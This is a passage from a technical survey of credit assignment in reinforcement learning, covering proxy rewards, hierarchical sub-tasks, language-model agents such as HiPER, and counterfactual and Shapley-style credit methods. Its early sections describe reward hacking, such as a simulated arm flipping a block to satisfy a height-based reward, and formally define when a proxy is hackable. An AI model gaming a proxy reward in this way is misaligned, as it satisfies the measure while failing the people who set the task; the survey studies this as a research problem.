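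Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, which was meant to show that the arm had lifted the block. The arm instead learned to turn the block upside down, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block. Unlike the bicycle, the arm could earn this reward with a single movement instead of a loop.

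More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote a batch of candidate reward functions, and the program trained a policy with each one and added a summary of the results to the next prompt. The final rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. A 2024 successor, *DrEureka*, also chose how to vary the simulation during training, and its policies transferred to real robots, including a four-legged one that balanced on a yoga ball.

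These results show that language models can write effective rewards when a separate measure of success is available to test them. They provide less evidence about tasks without such a measure, and the search would also favour any reward function that exploited a flaw in the measure. In Bahrpeyma's classification, generated code usually replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so the shaping theorems do not apply. He also mentions an approach closer to the theorem, in which a vision-language model (one that processes images as well as text) compares trajectories and the program uses the model's preferences to update a potential.

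### When is a proxy reward hackable?

The boat and the robot arm both followed a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal account of when this can go wrong in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π' such that

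J̃(π') > J̃(π) and J(π') < J(π).

Changing the policy can then increase the proxy while reducing the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable on that set.

A proxy can fail this condition, and so be hackable, even when its best policy is also a best policy for the task. If the proxy in the undiscounted courier example adds 0.1 to the task's reward for choosing the left aisle, its best policy is to take the key and go left, which is also a best policy for the task. But a robot that takes the key 90% of the time and always goes right has a true return of 0.72 and a proxy return of 0.72, while one that takes the key 85% of the time and always goes left has a true return of 0.68 and a proxy return of 0.78. A training run could move from the first policy to the second and record an improvement even though the true return fell.

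Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that proxy rewards are normally hackable. When policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often each pair occurs under the policy. Two rewards that rank policies differently point in different directions in the space of these frequencies. Unless one of them gives every policy the same return, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and adjusting the policy's action probabilities can produce that change.

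Potential-based shaping passes this test because it adds the same constant to every policy's return. Almost any other dense reward fails it, including many that work well in practice, because one harmful change is enough to fail, no matter how little it lowers the true return or how unlikely training is to find it. In the courier example, the true return falls by just 0.04.

Restricting the set of policies can make a proxy safe. If the courier must always take the key or never take it, and must always use the same aisle, only four policies remain. The two that take the key have a true return of 0.8 and a proxy return of at least 0.8, while the two that skip it have a true return of 0 and a proxy return of at most 0.1. The bonus for the left aisle cannot reverse this order, so the proxy is unhackable on these four policies. But neural networks trained by policy gradient have no such restriction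 by default, because they adjust probabilities continuously.

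## Dividing a task into sub-tasks, from the 1990s to language-model agents

Whereas shaping adds rewards to a task, hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task into sub-tasks, each with its own end point and often its own reward, so that an action is only a few steps from the feedback on it. In 1961 Minsky proposed giving credit for reaching subgoals, and by the early 1990s several researchers were building systems that learned this way.

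Dividing a task can greatly reduce the number of attempts a robot needs to learn it. A courier robot that must make ten correct choices at even odds before it tries the lock opens the door about once in 1,280 attempts. If the designer also rewards the fifth correct choice, the robot earns its first reward after about 32 attempts. Once it makes those five choices reliably, it completes the remaining five and opens the lock about once in 40 attempts. To add the intermediate reward, however, the designer has to know how to recognize that the robot is halfway.

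### Feudal learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) built a hierarchy of Q-learners to find a goal in a maze. They split the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares. Only the learners at the lowest level move the agent. Each learner above them, called a manager, gives the learner below it a command, such as to go to the next region north or to search for the goal in the current region. The command becomes part of the lower learner's state.

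Dayan and Hinton divided credit by a principle they called *reward hiding*. A manager rewards the learner below for carrying out a command, even if the command was a mistake. A learner that fails to carry out the command gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager wanted. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the agent has ever reached the final goal. A manager updates its values only when the levels below did what they were told. Under a second principle, *information hiding*, each level receives only its own command and a view of the maze no more detailed than its choices require.

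In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible commands, but it then learned the way to the goal much faster. Dayan and Hinton saw a similar pattern after they moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned how to move around the maze. They had made little effort to tune the learning parameters and advised caution in reading the results. The division also caused some detours. In one square near the edge, for example, the trained agent tended to go north when south was better. Each learner also had to learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including useless ones.

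### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a general definition of a course of action that lasts several steps. An *option* has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option
- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option stops on reaching state s

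One example is an option for opening a door. The agent may start the option wherever there is a door. It then follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options with a single set of values.

Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s'. Q-learning can then treat the whole stretch as one decision:

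R = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[R + γᵏ maxₒ' Q(s',o') − Q(s,o)]

This rule differs from the one-step rule only in that the reward covers k steps and the discount applies k times. For the courier, an option that takes the key and carries it to the lock has k = 2. At γ = 0.9, its value is 0.648, the same as taking the two actions separately.

With options, the reward affects the values of earlier states after fewer successes. With one-step updates, the value of the courier's start stayed at 0 until the third success, when it rose to 0.125. With the option and the same settings, it rises to 0.25 on the second success and 0.5 on the third. In a 100-step task made up of ten-step options, the start's value would first change on the tenth success instead of the hundredth.

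Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can improve on its plan by interrupting an option as soon as another choice looks more valuable. Interrupting limits the damage from an option that runs too long, but it does not show how to find good options.

### MAXQ and the value of a task as a sum

In the simplest form of the options method, a programmer writes the full policy of every option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method in which the programmer specifies only when each sub-task ends, which actions or smaller sub-tasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* for each way it can end. The program learns the policies, and within a sub-task it counts both the pseudo-reward and the ordinary rewards of the whole task.

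MAXQ stores value in pieces. If the agent is working on task i and starts the smaller task a in state s, then

Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

V(a,s) is the return the agent expects while it carries out sub-task a. The completion function C(i,s,a) is the discounted return it expects from the rest of task i after a ends. V(a,s) splits into the same two kinds of term, so the value of the whole task is a sum of these terms.

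Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Every action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20. The taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger's square.

| Part of the task | Expected return |
|---|---|
| The move north | −1 |
| Rest of "navigate to the passenger" | 0 |
| Rest of "get the passenger" (the pick-up) | −1 |
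| Rest of the whole task (seven moves, the put-down, the reward of 20) | +12 |
| Total | +10 |

If the passenger asks for a different destination, only the +12 changes. The program can therefore learn navigation once and use it to fetch and deliver the passenger, ignoring whether anyone is in the taxi. Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when it ignored irrelevant details. Without these simplifications, it did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method by Parr and Russell, or worse. Much of the advantage therefore came from making each sub-problem smaller, as well as from bringing the feedback closer.

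### The cost of judging a sub-task on its own

Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two exits and then walk to a goal, and every step costs 1.

| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from the exit to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A designer creates one sub-task for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal, with no pseudo-rewards. Leaving by the near exit has a return of −2 and leaving by the far exit −4, so the policy learned for the first sub-task uses the near exit. The policy for the second then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Each policy is optimal for its own sub-task, but the robot walks 10 steps when it could reach the goal in 7.

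Dietterich calls such a result *recursively optimal*, meaning that each sub-task's policy is the best one given the policies of the sub-tasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy has the highest return among all policies that the hierarchy permits, and here it takes the 7-step route. Even this policy may fall short of the true optimum. If the room also had a window that led to the goal in 5 steps, but the designer had not permitted climbing, no policy in the hierarchy could use the window.

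Pseudo-rewards of −8 at the near exit and −3 at the far one would close the gap, because the totals within the first sub-task would then be −10 and −7. These pseudo-rewards are the values of the two exits for the rest of the task, which also make an ideal potential for shaping. But if the designer already knew them, the program would have less left to learn. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses and corrects them from what the program learns. It converges on a hierarchically optimal policy, but has to solve the hierarchy repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning the undivided task.

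Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it allows a program to reuse the policy for a sub-task. For example, a program can use the same policy for leaving the room on any errand only if that policy does not depend on what the program does next.

### Reward machines

A programmer who writes a reward function usually knows the order in which things have to happen, but most learning methods use only the numbers that the function returns. *Reward machines*, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, give the learner access to that order. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) describe them as a kind of finite state machine, a small automaton that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. The mission "fetch the key, then open the lock, never enter the office" needs four states:

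| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | The robot takes the key | Has the key | 0 |
| No key yet | The robot enters the office | Failed | −1 |
| Has the key | The lock opens | Done | +1 |
| Has the key | The robot enters the office | Failed | −1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and pays 0.

The automaton's state also works as a memory. If the critic's input doesn't show whether the courier has the key, the critic assigns no credit for taking it. Adding the automaton's state to the input restores the advantage of +0.4 for taking the key.

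Toro Icarte and Klassen use the structure for learning in three ways, including automatic shaping and decomposition. In automatic shaping, a potential of 0.5 for the state "has the key" and 0 for the others would reproduce the courier's potential-based reward. In decomposition, the program learns a separate option for each transition, such as taking the key or opening the lock.

The remaining use is to learn about every automaton state from a single step. If the robot enters the office before it has the key, the program can also work out the reward the automaton would have given if the robot had been carrying the key. The reward is −1 in both cases, so the robot learns from one mistake to avoid the office at both stages of the mission. This requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can learn from steps that its current policy didn't choose. The technique is also narrower than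 counterfactual credit, because the program changes the automaton's state but leaves the robot's action unchanged.

Toro Icarte and Klassen report that these methods needed less experience and found better policies in tasks with either a table of values or continuous states. The designer still has to write the automaton and provide a reliable detector for each event. A finite automaton can express sequences, loops and conditions, but it cannot count without limit. No single reward machine can therefore require the robot to open as many doors as it has collected keys if the number of keys has no limit.

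### Sub-goals from language models

A language model can write its own sub-goals while it works on a task. In *HiPER*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), a model decides at every turn whether to keep its current sub-goal or switch to a new one, states the sub-goal in words, and chooses an action. On one household task, the trained agent wrote the sub-goal "find and cool a cup", kept it while looking on several countertops, and replaced it after picking up a cup.

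One model makes all three choices, and each choice gets its own credit. A critic with two outputs estimates V_high(s), the value of a state in which the model writes a new sub-goal, and V_low(s,g), the value of a state under sub-goal g. (ArCHer, an earlier method for language models, also has a two-level critic.) For planning, HiPER treats all the turns under one sub-goal as a single step, much as with an option. If the sub-goal starts at turn b and lasts k turns, with discounted reward R, its residual is

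δ_high = R + γᵏV_high(s_b₊ₖ) − V_high(s_b)

Actions get turn-by-turn residuals based on V_low. The last action under a sub-goal uses V_high for the state in which the next sub-goal begins, which links the two levels. HiPER then adds up the residuals at each level with fading weights, as generalized advantage estimation does. The credit for switching or keeping is

(q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s,g))

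where q is 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep, and β is the model's current probability of switching. Suppose the courier already holds the key, but its sub-goal is still "find the key". If a new sub-goal would be worth 0.8, continuing with the old one 0.3, and β is 0.5, then switching gets 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and keeping gets −0.25.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which also compares steps that different attempts took from the same state, reached 90.8% and 75.2%.

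HiPER prompts the model to state explicit sub-goals, which could help even without a change in credit assignment. Peng and colleagues therefore used the same prompt with other methods when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The comparison includes PPO, a standard actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy update.

| Method | Success with the usual prompt | Success with the sub-goal prompt |
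|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

The prompt alone accounts for about half of HiPER's lead over ordinary PPO. The other half is harder to attribute, because HiPER also penalizes the model slightly on every turn that it keeps its sub-goal. Without this penalty, success fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below PPO with the same prompt. Penalties from 0.1 to 0.5 all gave success rates above 90%. The experiments therefore support combining two-level credit with the penalty, but not using two-level credit alone.

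The penalty is an extra reward that doesn't have the potential form. At 0.3 per turn, the best setting, keeping sub-goals for 30 turns reduces the total reward by 9, while success earns 10. Peng and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from committing to one sub-goal for a whole attempt. They report that switching became more frequent early in training and then settled down.

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found the opposite problem when they ran HiPER's released code on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training, the model replaced a sub-goal only one turn old on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. A sub-goal that lasts one turn does little more than describe the next action, and planning credit covers the same single turn as action credit. The penalty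 for keeping a sub-goal may contribute, since it makes switching relatively more rewarding.

STAC lowers the credit for switching sub-goals too early or keeping one too long, with rough limits of two and eight turns. It leaves the task's rewards, the critic and the credit for sub-goals and actions unchanged. Early replacement fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, where sub-goals lasted an average of 4.0 and 2.9 turns, respectively.

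| Model and benchmark | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, each taken at its best checkpoint. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 16.0 points, and at the final checkpoint the interval includes zero. One of the HiPER runs ended with almost none of its output in the required format, which lowers the average that STAC is compared with. The change in how long sub-goals lasted is clearer than the size of the gain in success.

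### How a division can fail

A program can satisfy a sub-goal as written without achieving its purpose. If the courier earns a reward for reaching the lock, it can collect the reward without the key, and the door never opens. Dietterich found this kind of mistake easy to make. In a version of his two-room maze, he considered a sub-task for the second room that ended when the robot reached the goal or left the room. From most squares a door was nearer than the goal, so the robot would return to the first room. The sub-task there was to leave again, so the robot would loop forever. The remedy is to define the end of a sub-task by what the next one needs, such as being at the lock with the key. Milestone rewards for agents that operate computers carry the same risk.

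HiPER gives no reward for completing a sub-goal, so it does not reward such false progress. But it also lacks the early rewards that made the ten-choice task easier, so the model can learn only if it already completes a whole task occasionally. With the sub-goal prompt, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2.9% of ALFWorld tasks.

Some requirements apply to the mission as a whole, and a designer may leave them out of every sub-task. Suppose the shortest way to the key runs through the office. If one sub-task rewards fetching the key, another rewards opening the lock, and neither includes the −1 for the office, both can succeed every time while the mission fails every time. Copying the penalty into both sub-tasks solves this, but a limit that the sub-tasks share is harder to divide. Suppose the robot in the two-exit room has to reach the goal within 8 steps. The first sub-task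 takes 2 steps and the second takes 8, so the robot misses the deadline even though it completes each sub-task as fast as possible from where that sub-task starts. A reward machine could include the deadline, but only with extra states to count the steps. HiPER's prompt repeats the full task at every turn, so its model at least receives the missing requirement before it chooses an action, whereas a separate low-level model given only the sub-goal would not.

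Credit can also be misassigned between levels, when a planner's choice is penalized because the low-level policy executes it poorly. Suppose the courier's planner can choose "fetch the key" or "ring the bell", and ringing the bell gets the door open 20% of the time. The low-level policy still gets the key on only 10% of its tries, so fetching the key is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and ringing the bell 0.2. If the planner chooses each half the time, its average is 0.14, which gives the key an advantage of −0.06 and the bell +0.06. The planner learns to ring the bell, and the low-level policy gets less and less practice at fetching the key, even though the key would be the better choice once the policy succeeded on more than 25% of tries.

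The advantages are correct for the current low-level policy, but they poorly predict what it could learn to do. The same is true of HiPER's planning residual, because it depends on the states that the low-level actions reached. Feudal learning excludes the failed tries from the manager's updates, so the manager would value fetching the key at 0.8 from the first time the robot got it. The low-level policy also earns a reward for getting the key whether or not the door opens. However, if the key is out of the robot's reach, every try is excluded, and the manager gets no evidence against its command. Dayan and Hinton needed a time-out for commands that lower levels could not carry out.

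## Tracing a final result back to earlier actions: redistribution, hindsight and counterfactuals, 2002 to 2021

Dividing a task into sub-tasks brings feedback closer to each action, but someone has to decide where to divide it. Other methods keep the task whole and work backwards from the result. Some look for the earlier steps that changed the expected return. Others compare what happened with what would have happened if one action, or one member of a team, had been different.

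### Paying out the return early

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a model on complete attempts to predict the final return from the steps so far. If ĝₜ is the model's prediction after step t, the learner's reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

Rₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

For the courier, an accurate model predicts 0.4 before the robot acts, 0.8 once it has the key, still 0.8 after it takes either aisle, and 1 when the lock opens.

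| Attempt | Key | Aisle | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken, door opens | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Key taken, lock jams | +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Key skipped | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The +0.2 at the lock is due to luck, since the robot tries the lock the same way when it jams. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, a final reward makes up the difference, so the redistributed rewards on every attempt add up to the return minus the initial prediction of 0.4. They replace the task's own reward and, like potential-based shaping, leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

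The redistributed rewards in the table equal the temporal-difference residuals of an exact critic. RUDDER differs in how a learner can use them and in how the model learns to predict. Once the robot has the key, its later rewards average 0, because the aisle gives no reward and the lock gives an average of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A learner can therefore estimate the advantage of taking the key by averaging only the immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that later rewards average 0 exactly when each step's expected reward equals the change in action value since the previous step.

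The model is an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that it carries from step to step. It trains on the actual return of each attempt, so information about the reward does not have to pass backwards one state at a time. Its memory can also record that the robot took the key when later states do not show this. When later states do show it, the model can predict the result perfectly from the last state alone, without learning that the moment of taking the key mattered. Giving the model the differences between consecutive states solves this problem. The key then appears in the input only at the step when the robot takes it, so the model has to store that event.

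Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks with long delays. In one, the agent's first action decides whether it earns a bonus at the end, while random events along the way add noise to the final reward. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed an average of 3,520 attempts to learn the task, and a learner that averaged whole returns needed 10,921. With a delay of 50 steps, RUDDER needed 3,884 and the other learner needed 73,243. The researchers suggest that the speed-up is exponential in the delay, but the slower method's learning time grew about sevenfold here while the delay grew fivefold, which is closer to proportional.

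Another task compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping. At a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed just over 1,000 attempts, while standard shaping needed between 170,000 and 190,000 with three different potentials taken from RUDDER's own model. A potential equal to the policy's exact value would in principle produce the same rewards as RUDDER, so the result applies to these three potentials and not to shaping in general. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left learning from whole returns out of this comparison, though they report that it also solves the task very quickly.

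PPO's final score was higher with RUDDER on 29 of 52 Atari games and lower on the other 23. In Bowling, where the reward arrives more than 200 frames after the throw, the score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero it fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attributed to false rewards from the model. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO scored 0 both with and without RUDDER, because there was no reward to redistribute. Each score is an average of only three training runs.

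Wrongly assigned rewards can mislead a learner. Suppose the model wrongly raises its prediction to 0.9 when the courier takes the left aisle. The left aisle then receives a reward of +0.1, and the average reward at the lock falls by 0.1 to compensate. The total is still correct, so the best policy for the total reward is still the best policy for the task. But a learner that looks only at immediate rewards in order to learn faster now prefers the left aisle. That does no harm here, but the same error could do harm where the choice affects the result.

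Later work simplified the predictor. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes methods that directly learn a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. It also describes one that saves computation by fitting the return from a random selection of steps. Another method, IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the return, a division that Minsky doubted in 1961.

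### Credit in hindsight

When the courier's door opens, an observer who missed the start can be certain that the robot took the key, but learns nothing about which aisle it used. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned this kind of inference into a measure of credit. Let h(a|s,z) be the probability that the agent chose action a in state s, given that the attempt ended with return z. The credit for the action is

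(1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s,z)) × z

The robot takes the key with probability 0.5, and on successful attempts h is 1. Taking the key therefore gets a credit of (1 − 0.5/1) × 1 = 0.5 when the door opens and 0 when the lock jams. The average over attempts with the key is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the true advantage. For the left aisle, both probabilities are 0.5, so its credit is 0 on every attempt. With REINFORCE, the aisle's credit is 0 only on average, over many attempts.

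The formula gives the wrong credit for skipping the key. The return is then always 0, so the credit is always 0, although the true advantage is −0.4. The theorem behind the formula assumes that every action could have led to every possible return, and a robot without the key can never open the door. If the door opened for such a robot 1% of the time, the formula would be correct on average, but the credit for skipping the key would be 0 on 99 attempts in 100 and −39.5 on the other one. An estimate that depends on such rare, large values needs a great many attempts.

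A second version avoids this by looking at the states the agent reached instead of the return:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · h(a|s,sₖ)/π(a|s) · rₖ ]

The sum covers the later steps of an attempt, and the average covers all attempts, whichever action the agent took first. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π is how many times more likely the agent is to reach state sₖ if it takes action a than if it follows its policy. Taking the key raises the chance of standing at the lock with the key from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2, and skipping the key lowers it to 0, a ratio of 0. The robot collects its reward on 40% of attempts, so the estimates are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0 × 0.4 = 0, both correct. The method is a form of counterfactual credit because every successful attempt updates the values of both actions, including the one the robot didn't take.

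The experiments used three small tasks, with 100 runs of each. In the first, the agent could walk along a chain of states or take a shortcut to the goal at any step. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor even after 1,000 attempts, whereas the hindsight estimates stayed closer to the true value.

The two versions performed differently on the other two tasks. In one, the first choice decides the final reward, and the states in between look alike and give random rewards. The state-based version handled this noise best. The return-based version did no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because the return contains the noise and the model had to learn its distribution. In the other, the agent chooses between two actions that usually lead to different states with similar, noisy rewards. Both versions beat the policy gradient when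 the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return-based version did when the agent could not. The courier example is similar. If the state at the lock does not show the key, the state-based ratio is 1 for both actions, so neither gets any credit.

In practice a program has to learn h from its own attempts, and h changes whenever the policy does. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected this to be easier than learning a model of the environment, since h only has to distinguish among actions and most tasks have far fewer actions than states. This argument is weaker when an action is a paragraph of text, a problem that hindsight methods for language-model agents share. Harutyunyan and colleagues left large neural networks to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed two basic open questions: how to learn h from limited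 data, and how to combine the method with a value baseline. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also treated estimating the ratio as a practical obstacle.

### Difference rewards for a team

When several agents share one reward, each agent's credit is mixed with the effects of everyone else's actions. Suppose 100 couriers work on separate doors and each receives the total number of doors opened. One courier can change the total by at most 1, but the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the courier will struggle to tell whether its own key mattered.

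Wolpert and Tumer developed a remedy known as *difference rewards*. Agent i receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if i had taken some default action c:

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, c))

Here u is the list of all agents' actions, and u₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's. For the couriers, subtracting the second term leaves only the agent's own door. In one version, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* sets everything the agent affects to zero, as if the agent "had never existed". The result is called the wonderful life utility. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* applies the idea to network routing and explains that the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents' activity.

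The method also aligns each agent's reward with the team's. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i actually did, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

The second term is harder to obtain because the team never experienced that outcome. A designer needs a simulator that can replay the situation with one action changed, and must run a separate replay for each agent. The designer also has to choose the default. If one robot fetches the key and another opens the door, the fetcher's contribution is 1 when the default is to do nothing, but 0.5 when the default is a substitute that fetches the key half the time.

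### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced both the simulator and the default action with a critic. Their method, COMA, trains one critic that sees the whole situation and all the agents' actions. The agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on what it can see for itself. The advantage of agent i is

Aᵢ(s,u) = Q(s,u) − Σ_a πᵢ(a) Q(s,(u₋ᵢ, a))

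The second term averages the value over all of agent i's possible actions, weighted by its policy, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an earlier measure of the same form, the aristocrat utility, which compares an agent's action with its average action.

Suppose a fetcher and an opener each do their job with probability 0.5, and the door opens only if both do. The team's average reward is 0.25. The table shows the credit each robot gets under each of two baselines, that average and COMA's.

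| What happened | Ordinary baseline, each robot | COMA, fetcher | COMA, opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only the opener worked | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only the fetcher worked | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Neither worked | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, an opener that did its job is penalized when the fetcher is absent, whereas COMA penalizes only the fetcher. The average policy update is the same with either baseline, but COMA's has half the variance. When neither robot works, however, COMA gives neither any credit or blame, because changing one robot's action alone would not have opened the door.

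COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent i's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs only ten outputs, whereas a critic with one output for every combination of actions would need an impractical 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its immediate surroundings. A program cannot set StarCraft to an arbitrary past state, so they could not compute difference rewards by replay. The table gives average win rates.

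| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% |

On three of the four maps, sharing a critic accounts for more of the gain than using the counterfactual baseline. COMA consistently outperforms the shared critic with an ordinary baseline, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the battle between wraiths. On the hardest map, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of battles. The units received rewards for damage throughout the fight, so these results are about assigning credit among agents and show little about long delays.

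In COMA, the difficulty shifts to the critic, which has to estimate the value of combinations of actions that the team may have rarely or never tried. Foerster and colleagues expected the critic to be harder to train for large teams, and found that exploring joint actions was already the main obstacle to using more agents.

### The Shapley value

Difference rewards can be a poor measure of each agent's contribution. For example, two robots might share a reward of 1 for opening a door. If both robots are needed, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the reward. If either robot could have opened the door alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0 even though the door is open.

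The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a coalition, avoids both results. Let v(C) be the reward that a group C of agents would earn by itself, and let N be the set of all n agents. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that does not contain i. In effect, each agent receives the average amount it adds when the agents join one at a time in a random order.

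If two robots can succeed only together, v = 1 for the pair and v = 0 for either robot alone or for the empty group. Each robot adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Each case has weight 1/2, so each robot's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If either robot could succeed alone, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each share is again 0.5.

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the full team reward, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, so a third robot that only watched the door open would get 0.

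A fair division is not always the best training signal. Suppose that either robot could open the door alone, and that each robot sent reduces the team's reward by 0.2. The team earns 0.8 if one robot goes and 0.6 if both go. When both go, each robot's difference reward, measured against staying at home, is −0.2, which correctly discourages sending both. Each robot's Shapley value is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (−0.2) = +0.3, so a robot that received this as its reward for turning up would keep turning up.

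The calculation also needs the value of every possible group, of which there are 1,024 for 10 agents and more than a million for 20. Most of these groups never act alone, so a program has to simulate them or learn to predict their rewards. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the Shapley value to tasks with many steps and used it to develop two learning algorithms, SHAQ and SQDDPG. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the "notorious" instability of existing Shapley methods to the need to learn so many group values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, describes the full calculation as intractable and instead compares the result with and without one agent. This approximation again gives each of two interchangeable agents a credit of 0.

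### Why learned critics remained the usual choice

A critic learns from the same attempts as the policy, without replays, and only has to be accurate enough to show which actions are better. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a measure of credit guides the policy and how easily a program can learn it. Action values capture a statistical association between actions and returns. This association is less informative than a causal effect and less likely to hold when the environment changes, but it is much easier to learn and is enough to choose good actions.

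The evidence gave practitioners little reason to adopt more elaborate methods. Hindsight credit assignment had succeeded on three small diagnostic tasks, and RUDDER lowered the final score on almost half of the Atari games. RUDDER's largest gains came when rewards were long delayed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warned that it might not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time. They also said it was weak on very long sequences, where better credit assignment would be most useful.

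The more developed versions also used critics. On Atari, RUDDER blended its redistributed rewards with the ordinary advantage and gave them no weight when the model's predictions were poor. COMA uses a critic with a different baseline, and state-based hindsight uses an ordinary value estimate wherever it cuts an attempt short. Counterfactual comparison became more practical with text, because a program can restart a language model from any point in a half-written solution and measure how often it reaches the right answer.

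## Reward models that score each reasoning step, from 2022

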